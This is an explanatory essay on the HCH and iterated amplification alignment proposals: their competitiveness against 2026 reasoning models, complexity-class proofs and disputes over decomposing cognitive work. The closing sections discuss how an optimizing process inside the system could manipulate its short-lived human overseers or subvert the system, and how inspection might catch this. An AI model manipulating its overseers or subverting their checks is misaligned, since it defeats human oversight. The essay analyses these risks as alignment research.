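In Hubinger's last proposal, the developer trains a separate agent by reinforcement learning and trains M to help H predict what that agent will do. The developer then discards the agent and deploys only M. If HCH can fully predict the agent, M can satisfy both goals at once and the limit is still HCH. M gains the agent's skill only to the extent that H, with M's help, can reproduce it.

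#### Giving H software

Giving H tools raises this limit, because every copy of H gets them too. If H has a calculator and can run programs, the target is a different and more capable HCH. For example, a person with a chess engine can find a good move without a tree of helpers.

In the extreme case, H could run a rival developer's best model and pass on its answers. HCH would then match that model on every question, but people would no longer be doing the thinking, so the argument for HCH's safety would no longer apply. A sensible developer would allow tools whose results H can check and forbid programs that nobody understands. That rule might well be worth having, but it limits what HCH can do, and anyone who relies on it to argue that HCH is safe should account for the lost capability.

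### Quality, speed and cost

HCH is defined by its answer to each question, and the definition includes no delay or price. Any limit HCH sets is therefore on the quality of answers. A customer choosing between AI systems also cares about speed and price.

If someone breaks into a computer network, a ten-level tree of Hughs might devise an excellent response after 1.1 billion hours of work. A model that gives the same response in two seconds is much more useful than a real tree would be, and a model that gives a slightly worse response just as fast may be nearly as good. Many jobs don't require the tree. To answer routine letters from customers, a model only has to write as well as one competent person, at a low price. Whether HCH is capable enough matters mainly for work that one person can't do well.

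M answers faster than the tree, but it is again limited by what the learner can do, because it has to do in one computation what the tree does in a billion separate steps. This may be impossible for some questions. The developer can then let M take H's role and call other copies of M, which may improve the answer but takes longer.

A more capable HCH would not by itself make M more efficient to train. Training efficiency depends on how many hours of human work the method needs and how much M learns from each answer. Hubinger points out that M can stand in for H during training, either on a fixed share of the questions or whenever M is confident. If people handled only one question in a hundred, at an hour each, 1,000 hours of their time would cover 100,000 questions. He also suggests that M may learn more efficiently from ratings than from imitation, because judging an answer is usually easier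 than writing one. But he isn't sure of this, since a strong language model could give M detailed feedback by measuring how close it came to H's answer.

### The competition in late 2026

"Competitive" is a relative term, and the models used for comparison have changed a great deal. In May 2020, Hubinger's example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2. In 2021, OpenAI researchers gave a newer model a set of simple school maths problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) reports that the researchers were delighted when the model scored 55%, compared with 60% for a group of children aged nine to 12.

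The main rivals now are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes one from July 2025 that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had developed it as a general reasoning model, using reinforcement learning and a lot of computation while answering, and it worked for hours without software tools. A model trained by reinforcement learning can keep any method that earns reward, so it doesn't have to say what a person would say. Mathematics suits this kind of training because, as Mint explains, answers are right or wrong and models can learn from their mistakes.

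On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of 27%. For 42% of the 372, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One result is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

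The model needed surprisingly little help. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

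A month earlier, OpenAI had used a very different method to settle whether the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports roughly 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output. This sounds more like HCH, but each agent produced about 13 million tokens on average, while a Hugh who typed nonstop at 40 words a minute would produce 2,400 words in his hour. Both of OpenAI's methods therefore relied on much longer stretches of work than any single Hugh gets.

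A model trained to imitate an unlimited tree of people would have to match these achievements, which in mathematics means proving new theorems for perhaps a few hundred dollars each. The achievements don't show what the tree itself could or couldn't prove, but they make HCH's own limits more important. HCH with a fixed person, time limit and set of tools never improves, while learners have improved enormously. When learners struggled with school arithmetic, they were plainly the main obstacle, because they couldn't have copied a capable HCH. With a learner that can settle open problems, HCH itself may limit what the method can achieve.

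Mathematics offers a way around this. If a computer has checked a proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter much whether the prover was trying to help. H could use a rival's model to find proofs and accept only those that pass the check. This is close to what Hubinger calls STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. He thinks such a model could bring huge economic benefits but could not help align later AI systems, because its safety depends on its never modeling people. HCH would still have to handle questions such as which transit system to build. On those questions, the rivals' strength is much harder to state, because nobody has the correct answers needed to measure it.

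### Why nobody can test HCH directly

The simplest test of whether HCH is capable enough, giving it a few hundred hard questions and marking the answers, is impractical even for a small version. Staffing one ten-level tree for an hour per person, at 50 dollars an hour, would cost more than 55 billion dollars and produce a single answer. The tree also wouldn't be HCH, because it would be staffed by about a billion different people with their own knowledge and habits.

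Testing a trained model doesn't prove whether HCH is weak or strong. The model might fail a question because HCH would fail it too, because the learner is too weak, or because the developer stopped training too soon. If the model succeeds, it may have generalised in a way that HCH wouldn't.

Researchers can compute the whole HCH tree only when H is simple enough to be a computer program. This was true of the 2018 shuffling task, where a computer could compare the tree's answers with the model's. When H is a person, researchers can only study smaller trees, or replace the person with an idealised reasoner and prove what the full tree would do.

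## What could an ideal HCH compute in principle?

An unlimited tree of people who exchange only short messages can carry out computations exponentially longer than any one of them could alone. If the messages can also contain pointers to stored data, the tree can solve any problem a computer program can solve. Both results come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The proofs replace the people with programs, and researchers disagree about how much the proofs show.

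### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, and it measures how the work grows with the length n of the input. Four classes matter for HCH:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Checking whether a list is in alphabetical order is one.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.
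- EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Perfect play in Go on boards of any size, with no limit on turns, is one of the hardest.
- R contains every problem for which some program always stops with the right answer.

Each class contains the one before it. For instance, EXP contains PSPACE because a program with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats one.

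Exponential time grows far faster than polynomial time. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take the same computer 40 trillion years.

### Replacing the person with a program

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the modelling step. It replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, chosen to suit the problem, and gave the AI models unlimited computing power. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) does the same for iterated amplification. Hubinger assumes that H can reliably solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and that asking the model M a question takes H a single step. M's work doesn't count towards H's running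 time, just as waiting for a reply doesn't count towards Hugh's time limit.

In Hubinger's terms, a training method *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which every model that is optimal for the training objective answers all instances correctly. In imitative amplification, an optimal M gives the answer that H would give with M's help, so M = Amp(M). If M instead imitates H working without helpers, the method accesses only P.

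The definition puts no limit on how much computation M needs. It concerns trust. Someone who knew that M was optimal could rely on its answers to any problem in the class, even though H couldn't check them.

### Weak HCH, one cell at a time

In weak HCH, copies of H exchange only text of polynomial length. One way to find out what such a tree can do is to ask which Turing machines it can follow. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules for what to write and where to move. Any ordinary program can run on one with only a polynomial slowdown.

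In Hubinger's first proof, each copy of H received the whole tape of a Turing machine, applied one rule and passed the updated tape to the next copy. The tape had to fit in a message, so the proof reached only PSPACE. A commenter pointed out that a copy can instead ask about a single cell at a single time step, which shows that weak HCH can reach EXP. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and said he was already working on a similar proof.

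Consider a machine that adds one to a binary number. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one cell to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 011, which is three, it produces 100, which is four:

| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | 0 | 1 | 1 (head) |
| 1 | blank | 0 | 1 (head) | 0 |
| 2 | blank | 0 (head) | 0 | 0 |
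| 3 | blank | 1 (head, stopped) | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in the tree sees this table. Suppose a copy of H has to say what is in cell 1 at time 3. The head moves at most one cell per step, so she only needs to know about cells 0, 1 and 2 at time 2. She asks three other copies, who reply "blank", "0, with the head" and "0". A head on a 0 writes 1 and stops, so she answers "1, with the head stopped".

The copy who reported on cell 1 at time 2 worked the same way. She asked about cells 0, 1 and 2 at time 1 and learned that the head was on cell 2, reading a 1, so it must have moved left into cell 1. Questions about time 0 need no helpers, because every question includes the original input and the copy can read the digit from it. Each question is about an earlier time than the question that led to it, so the recursion always ends.

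To settle a yes-or-no problem, H has to know which cell will hold the machine's answer and when to read it. A programmer can make any machine return to cell 1 and write its answer there before it stops. If the machine runs in exponential time, H can also calculate a time by which it must have finished. She then asks what cell 1 contains at that time.

The deadline may be an exponentially large number, but it takes little space to write down. For a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, H can ask:

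What is in cell 1 at time 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376?

The head moves at most one cell per step, so the cell numbers have no more digits than the times. A number as large as 2 to the power n³ has about n³ binary digits, which is polynomial in n. Each copy reads a question of polynomial length, subtracts one from the time, asks three questions and applies a rule. A polynomial-time H can easily do all of that, even when the full history of the tape would be too long for anyone to write out.

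The tree is very wasteful, though. The question about time 3 takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies, who answer only 16 different questions. For time t, the tree has (3ᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/2 copies and (t + 1)² different questions. A tree of 1.1 billion Hughs would compute 18 steps of the machine, which one Hugh could do with a pencil in a few minutes.

Amplification training would avoid most of the repetition, because M could learn the answer to each question once. But each round of training adds only one level to the tree, so following the machine for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

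Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove essentially the same result in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* for language models that call fresh copies of themselves. Each call returns the machine's state, the position of its head or the contents of one cell. Following T steps takes on the order of 4ᵀ calls unless earlier answers are stored. A model that calls itself this way needs an exponentially smaller working context than one that does all its reasoning in a single text.

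### Why weak HCH stops at EXP

Hubinger's proofs establish lower bounds, so they leave open whether weak HCH can do more. A counting argument, which his post doesn't include, gives a matching upper bound.

Suppose no question is longer than L bits. Then there are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ possible questions, and an ordinary computer can make a table with a row for each. It goes through the table repeatedly, running H on every unanswered question and looking up the replies to her subquestions in the table. If a reply is missing, it leaves that question for a later pass.

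As long as no question leads back to itself, each pass fills at least one new row until the table is complete. The computer therefore needs at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ passes over 2ᴸ⁺¹ rows, or 2²ᴸ⁺² runs of H. Since L is polynomial in n and each run takes polynomial time, the total time is exponential. Weak HCH can therefore solve exactly the problems in EXP.

If some questions loop, their rows stay blank, and the argument no longer determines what HCH would answer. The bound also requires every copy to have the same limits on time and message length, set by the original question, just as every Hugh has the same hour. If a copy's limits grew with the length of the question she received, each copy could send a slightly longer question than the last. The tree could then pass along a tape of any size, so the bound would fail.

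Yang and colleagues use the same table-filling method to prove a corresponding upper bound for a wide family of AI systems that call themselves. They treat calls that never return as undefined. The bound still holds if the system has tools that run within similar limits, so a calculator may save Hugh a lot of time, but it doesn't move weak HCH into a larger complexity class.

### Trees with fewer levels

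Asking about single cells needs a tree as deep as the machine's running time. If the tree's depth is only polynomial in n, weak HCH solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.

An ideal HCH of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work through the tree one branch at a time. The computer keeps notes only for the copies on the path from the top to its current position, and reuses the memory when it finishes a branch. A tree with 100 levels and ten questions per copy has more than 10⁹⁹ copies, but the computer never needs notes on more than 100 of them at once. Irving and colleagues list recursion over an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth as an example of a PSPACE problem.

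The halving trick from the 2018 shuffling task shows that such a tree can solve every problem in PSPACE. Suppose H has a full description of a machine's tape and wants to know what it will look like after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. She asks one copy for the tape after 2⁹⁹ steps, then gives that tape to a second copy, which works out the remaining 2⁹⁹. At the 101st level, each copy carries out a single step. If a machine with polynomial memory ever stops, it does so within exponentially many steps, so a polynomial number of levels is enough.

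With this method, 1.1 billion Hughs could follow a machine for 537 million steps, compared with 18 steps if they ask about single cells. But the method works only for machines whose whole tape fits in a message.

Yang and colleagues find that two levels are enough for PSPACE in their setting. Their top level can start new copies indefinitely, whereas a Hugh with a fixed hour can ask only a limited number of questions. Two levels of Hughs therefore contain only polynomially many people, and a single computer could do all their work in polynomial time.

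Irving and colleagues proved that, under the same modelling step, debate between two AIs with unlimited computing power also reaches PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates this result.

### Strong HCH and pointers

Strong HCH lets copies refer to things they can't read in full. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how such references might work. When H creates a helper, she gets a pointer to it, say @1. When she messages that helper, she gets a reply and a new pointer, @2, which refers to the helper as it is after the exchange. @1 still refers to the helper as it was before, so she can go back and ask it something else. Messages can contain pointers, so one copy can hand another a huge document or a long-running conversation.

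Hubinger uses pointers to remove the limit on the tape. He stores the tape as a chain of cells, each containing a symbol and pointers to its neighbors. A copy of H receives the machine's current state and a pointer to the cell under the head, applies one rule, and asks another copy to continue from the new position. The question stays short however long the tape gets, so strong HCH can simulate any machine that eventually stops and therefore accesses all of R.

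No finite tree can go beyond R when H is a program, because an ordinary computer could simulate the whole tree. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in general whether a given program will ever stop, so strong HCH couldn't either.

Addresses in an unlimited store have no maximum length, so H can't always read or copy one as text in a fixed time. Strong HCH therefore has to assume that she can handle a pointer of any size as a single object, which no physical computer allows.

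### Which gaps are proved

P and EXP are known to be different classes. If they were the same, giving H an unlimited tree of helpers would add nothing in this theory. The short proof that they differ uses a question about programs. Given its own text of n characters as input, does a program answer "no" within 2ⁿ steps? A computer can answer this in exponential time by running the program for up to 2ⁿ steps.

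Now suppose that some polynomial-time program Q could answer the question for every program, and that we run Q on its own text. If Q answers "yes", it hasn't answered "no", so it is wrong. If Q answers "no", it has done so within 2ⁿ steps, provided its text is padded with enough useless lines, so the right answer was "yes". Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists. A similar argument shows that R is larger than EXP.

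No one has proved that PSPACE differs from P or that it differs from EXP, though at least one of these must be true because P and EXP differ. Yang and colleagues say it is widely believed that PSPACE and EXP differ. If PSPACE equals P, a tree of polynomial depth can solve only the problems that a single polynomial-time H can solve. Few researchers expect this, but it hasn't been ruled out.

Two AI results from late 2026 concern related questions, but neither changes this. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The hypothesis concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, which lies between P and PSPACE. The proof that P differs from EXP doesn't rely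 on it. In November, the two companies published independent, computer-checkable proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. These proofs don't settle whether P equals NP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### Do the proofs apply to people?

Several readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* doubted that H's complexity class has much to do with people. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, but a person has fixed limits. One commenter noted that they could solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) is thought to lie outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

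Taken literally, this is right. Hugh's hour never gets longer, so there is a longest question he can read, and complexity classes don't apply to a finite list of questions. But the construction still works quite well under fixed limits. Suppose a message can hold 3,000 characters, and the copies use 1,000 of them for the time step and 1,000 for the cell number. They can then follow a calculation for up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, provided its input and rules fit in the rest. Each copy has plenty of time in an hour to subtract one from the time step, ask three questions and apply a rule. The tree does need an absurdly large number of copies who never make a mistake.

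Another reader pointed out that a problem can be in P without anybody knowing how to solve it. In the reader's example, people ask a general AI to estimate how efficient a wind turbine design would be, and the AI invents a clever new method and runs it. The task never required exponential time, but people hadn't written the program yet. Much of what people want from advanced AI may be like this. Hubinger's definition requires only that a good strategy for H exists, so it doesn't cover the work of finding one.

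Exhaustive search can sometimes make up for not knowing a good method. To find a mathematical proof, the copies could try every text that fits in a message, adding one character per level, and check each finished text against the rules of logic. This way, an ideal HCH could settle any conjecture that has a short enough formal proof. It couldn't choose a transit system this way, because no one has a rule for recognising the best design.

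#### Models that fall short of the optimum

The proofs also assume an optimal M, and one commenter argued that this undermines the case for HCH's safety. Nobody can build an optimal M, because it would solve problems outside P, which no real machine can do in practice. The existing arguments that HCH and similar proposals are safe are about optimal models, so they don't establish that an actual trained model would be safe.

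A reply noted that this relied on PSPACE being larger than P, which is unproved. The improved result avoids that assumption by showing that an optimal M can solve every problem in EXP, which is known to be larger than P. Hubinger accepted the gist of the argument but didn't think it was necessarily bad news. He thought researchers need to find guarantees that also work away from the optimum. Another commenter compared the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which assume conditions that never hold in practice. The commenter still had much more faith in an algorithm that started from such a proof and was then modified based on experiments.

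That seems a reasonable defence of the proofs as a basic check on the method. The proofs also help show which limit matters for competitiveness. If ideal HCH can solve everything in EXP and no learner can, the learner is the bottleneck for any problem that H knows how to break up. Irving and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their result on debate, which was that in theory the only limits could be the models' capacity and people's ability to train them, rather than the supervision.

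An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of the shortfall. They trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to solve SAT puzzles by guessing one variable, calling itself on the simplified puzzle and trying the opposite value if that failed. Executed perfectly, this procedure would have solved every puzzle in the test. The model answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly, but only 64% of hard ones, which it hadn't seen in training. Random guessing would score 50%.

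Theorists working on debate have begun to replace the optimal models with limited ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only bounded computation, even if its opponent uses far more. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it is still an open problem to find protocols that work with further limits on the debaters' computing power.

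#### Simulation as a model of thinking

One commenter found the HCH proofs less convincing than the original proof about debate because the HCH proofs simulate Turing machines, and nobody expects HCH to solve real tasks that way. Each copy of the human carries out a step without needing to understand the calculation. In the debate proof, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check, which resembles the reason for expecting debate to reward honesty in practice.

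This objection has force because the simulation requires so little of H. Anyone who can subtract one and follow a list of rules is good enough, so a tree of careful twelve-year-olds belongs to the same complexity class as a tree of economists. But Christiano expects the choice of person to matter enormously on a question of political economy. The complexity results are the same for both trees, so they can't show which people, if any, would make HCH good at questions that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

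Hubinger later described the proofs as something like analogies that help in judging how powerful the proposals are in theory, and Irving and colleagues had said much the same about theirs. The proofs do settle one doubt about HCH by showing that many separate hours joined by typed messages can replace one long stretch of work, provided someone can write the work down as a program. The number of hours may be astronomically larger, though.

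In principle, the copies could even work out what Hugh would conclude after a thousand years of thought, if they had a complete description of his brain and strong HCH's pointers to store it. But no such description exists, and Hugh can't supply one by introspection. So when he splits up a question about transit systems, he has to rely on his own judgment about what to ask.

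## Can many short-lived people understand what none of them understands?

Copies can simulate a Turing machine without understanding its calculation because somebody has already written the program. When nobody has written one, some copy must understand the problem well enough to choose the next question. Every copy starts with the same knowledge and has the same short time to add to it, so subjects that take years to learn are an obvious difficulty.

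### What amplification can reach

In *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay he first posted in 2016, Christiano proposes two tools for working out how far amplification can go.

He starts with all the models that a developer could build, such as all neural networks with ten layers. One model is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in every situation that might arise in practice. A model N is reachable from a model M if a chain of buildable models leads from M to N, and amplifying each model in the chain gives something at least as good as the next one. If the chain is M₀, M₁, …, Mₖ, then at every step

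Amp(Mᵢ) ⪰ Mᵢ₊₁

where ⪰ means "at least as good as". The next model may be worse than the amplified team, which leaves room for the losses in distillation. (The essay says that each model should be "no better than" the amplification before it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is a different condition when each of two models is better in some situations.) Ideally, every buildable model would be reachable from one that returns only blanks.

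An obstruction is a division of the models into a low group and a high group, such that no low model, once amplified, is as good as any high one. Training that starts in the low group therefore stays there. Whenever a model is unreachable from the starting model, there is an obstruction. The low group is the starting model and everything reachable from it, and the high group is all the other models. No amplified low model can match a high one, because the high one would then be reachable and belong in the low group.

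Christiano wanted researchers to look for better ways to amplify and for obstructions at the same time, until the best known method reached the known limit. Proofs about weak HCH have achieved this for programs, with upper and lower bounds that match at EXP, but nobody has a matching pair of results for people.

A developer could know that a chain exists without knowing how to follow it. Another commenter, Chris Leong, noted that a worse model may amplify better than a better one. For instance, a model that often answers "I don't know" might be a more useful helper than one that answers more questions correctly but gives confident wrong answers to the rest.

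Christiano's example of an obstruction is a random function stored in one person's brain. Suppose Hugh's brain holds a function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn f's value for a string is to read the string to Hugh, one bit per second, and ask him. He can hear 3,600 bits in an hour.

If the tree is asked for f of a string with 3,601 bits, even a billion copies do no better than a coin toss. The copies can find f for any shorter string, but f is random, so those values carry no information about the longer one. But one Hugh with a few extra seconds gets the answer right. Training doesn't help either. If the model and the Hugh who consults it can find f only for strings of up to 3,600 bits, they can't train the next model to find it for longer ones.

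How much this matters depends on what f is about. If f is just noise, any other noise would work as well. But f might encode what Hugh values, which a person may need far more than a day to work out. Christiano thinks an AI could manage without this knowledge for a while. It would still know that people want to avoid anything terrible, stay in control and keep their AI from falling behind its competitors, and it could learn the rest from them later. One commenter worried that an AI with a crude idea of what counts as terrible could do something terrible before it learned more.

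Christiano worries most about an f that encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A rival's model might have learned f and outcompete one that hasn't. The example proves that adding people can't always substitute for giving each person more time, though real expertise is not random, and the tree may be able to rebuild much of it by other means.

### A textbook by people who don't know calculus

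Christiano's hard case is a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which relies on calculus throughout. In this version, each copy of H has one day, and H has never encountered calculus.

The natural plan needs at least one copy to understand general relativity, but it may be impossible to teach her the theory in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano writes that this "sounds like a hard problem."

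In a comment on Christiano's 2018 post, cousin_it proposed a limited version of the tree with ten levels, counting the top, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. This again gives about 1.1 billion people (1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹), but with a day each instead of an hour they do about 3 million years of work. Nine-tenths of them are at the bottom and have no helpers. cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that such a tree could solve. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies can pass pointers, but he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

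Three million years of work seems ample. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Doing that much work between those dates would take about 13,000 people working throughout, probably more mathematicians and physicists than the world had for most of that time. But Einstein had studied for many years by 1915, and no copy studies for more than a day. In the last comment of the thread, cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day at each level of the tree.

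The lower levels aren't hard to imagine. A copy at the bottom might use school algebra to check that (x + h)² − x² equals 2xh + h². The copy above her divides by h, notices that the result gets closer to 2x as h shrinks, and reports a rule for the slope of x². Other copies find rules for other functions and store them where any copy with a pointer can look them up.

A copy's day of work is harder to describe near the top of the tree. Somebody there has to decide whether the chapter on curved space should come before the one on gravity, and whether a student could follow it. She can't decide by reading the book, since she would need months to learn what is in it. She could test chapters on fresh copies, but a fresh copy can't follow chapter 20 without the first 19, and no copy lasts long enough to read them all.

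Christiano also considers letting a copy duplicate herself once she has built up useful context. Someone who spent the morning learning algebra could become a thousand people who all know algebra and each have an afternoon left. This avoids a lot of repeated study, but none of them can learn for more than a day.

His main answer is to divide the theory itself as well as the work. In a later discussion, he imagines copies passing around things like "the theory that reality is the only thing satisfying both A and B". One copy is responsible for A and another for B, and a third can reason about the combination without mastering either. He argues that copies can distribute anything that people can write down formally, including calculus. On this view, an expert's intuition is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that the tree, which has plenty of time, could reach by following formal rules.

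That is a good argument about derivations, but a textbook also has to be clear, and nobody has a formal theory of clear explanation that the copies could divide among themselves.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a system couldn't do. Yudkowsky answered that it couldn't invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. He repeated this answer in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published with Christiano's replies.

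To train a network, a program repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce its error. The slope of the error shows which way to move each weight. Knowing how the slopes themselves change would allow better steps, but for a network with a million weights, this information fills a table with a trillion entries, called the Hessian. Hessian-free methods never write the table out. They use the approximation

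Hessian × v ≈ (slopes at w + εv − slopes at w) / ε

where w is the list of current weights, v is a direction in which to move them and ε is a small number. Calculating the slopes twice therefore gives the table's effect in any one direction.

Hessian-free optimization was already out of fashion in 2018. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use it. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he knew of nothing similar for this method. Even if a comparison existed, he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

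The copies in Yudkowsky's challenge are bright but start out knowing only arithmetic, and each has one day, in which she can get as far as understanding algebra. He rules out having the copies act as the parts of a Turing machine that runs an artificial general intelligence. The proofs about weak and strong HCH don't meet his challenge, because their copies work in just that way. Yudkowsky compares a copy in such a system to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He also isn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

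When Yudkowsky asked what the tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a day and route phone numbers to one another, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

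The challenge combines two claims that are easier to assess separately:

- The copies can't invent Hessian-free optimization unless they run a program that they don't understand.
- If they do run such a program, their good intentions have no hold over what it does.

The claim about ability could be false while the claim about intentions is true, and the two need different evidence.

#### Could the copies do it?

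Christiano said the disagreement about ability was over "the decomposability of cognitive work", and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He couldn't test the example itself, because the machine learning of 2018 was far from able to invent algorithms. But he thought people with moderate training had a good chance of learning to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as parts of a computer, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader checked two years later, the demonstrations hadn't appeared. Christiano reported reasonable progress on somewhat easier physics questions, but much slower progress than he had hoped.

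In the comments, Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ on Christiano's research, raised a similar problem, using the example of working out how to upload a human brain to a computer. He thought any solution would need something like a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. He didn't see how HCH could do this unless the people in it became "human transistors".

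Christiano asked whether Zhu really believed that 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 years. They could try several approaches, look for the constraints on each, model the processes involved and check each model against many observations. Zhu agreed that they could probably match the one scientist. But he didn't think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have 190 years in total.

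His reason was the time each person needs to catch up. If n people have time T each, and each of them spends time s learning what the others have found, they do

n × (T − s)

of new work. Zhu guessed that s might be a day or two when T is a week, so most of the week is left. If s is as long as T, nothing is left, and a larger n makes no difference. Good summaries reduce s, and new discoveries tend to increase it.

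The commenter Vaniver thought that interesting scientific problems might well be of the hopeless kind. In his example, a scientist takes a week to digest everything that has happened so far, then vanishes, and her replacement does the same. Someone searching for a solution often keeps a lot in mind, including where she has already looked, what she concluded there and which places seem promising. With some methods, all of this fits in a compact table that one person can easily hand to the next. Vaniver doubted that this is usually true of creative work in science and engineering.

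Christiano's answer was again to spread the material over many copies, so that nobody has to digest all of it. He conceded that whether this works is an open question, and asked for examples of scientific knowledge that a long-lived expert can use but a group of short-lived people couldn't. So the dispute about ability comes down to how much of a subject a person must hold in her head to take the next useful step. If a small part is enough, s can stay small while the subject grows. (Sudden insight is a separate worry, because the person who has it often can't say what the steps were.)

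#### Would their intentions still count?

Yudkowsky's claim about intentions applies even if the tree succeeds. If kind and honest people operate the parts of a computer and none of them knows what it is calculating, their honesty has no effect on the output. Letting them break the rules when their conscience objects doesn't help much, because they can't tell whether the system is using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil. Similarly, the person in Searle's Chinese room can't order the dish she would like, because she doesn't understand the symbols.

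This is right about copies who blindly follow a program, and Christiano doesn't dispute it. He replies that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He plans to start with agents that aren't doing this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He says his case never depended on the idea that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning.

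One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness, arguing that even ordinary people who work for someone else have reasons to serve themselves. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal, not claimed to have reached it. He listed problems that still concerned him, such as ideas that spread among the copies of H because they spread easily, and harmful planning that might sometimes arise in a copy.

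If the tree is big enough to run a powerful search for whatever earns the copies' approval, Yudkowsky expects the search to find a way to manipulate them, because people with one day to live and an IQ of 90 "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that this would leave the original problem unsolved.

Christiano's proposed defence also depends on dividing up the task. The copies may adopt a theory because it predicts well, even though they can't understand it, and that theory might contain a goal-directed process. To do harm, the process would have to reason about how to subvert the system. If the copies can divide the work of understanding that reasoning, they can catch it. Christiano thinks this inspection should be easier than the search that found the theory. If so, the tree could safely use some results that it couldn't have produced step by step.

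Someone who knows no calculus can run Hessian-free optimization on a computer and see that neural networks learn faster with it. But that test doesn't show what the people or programs using the method are trying to achieve.

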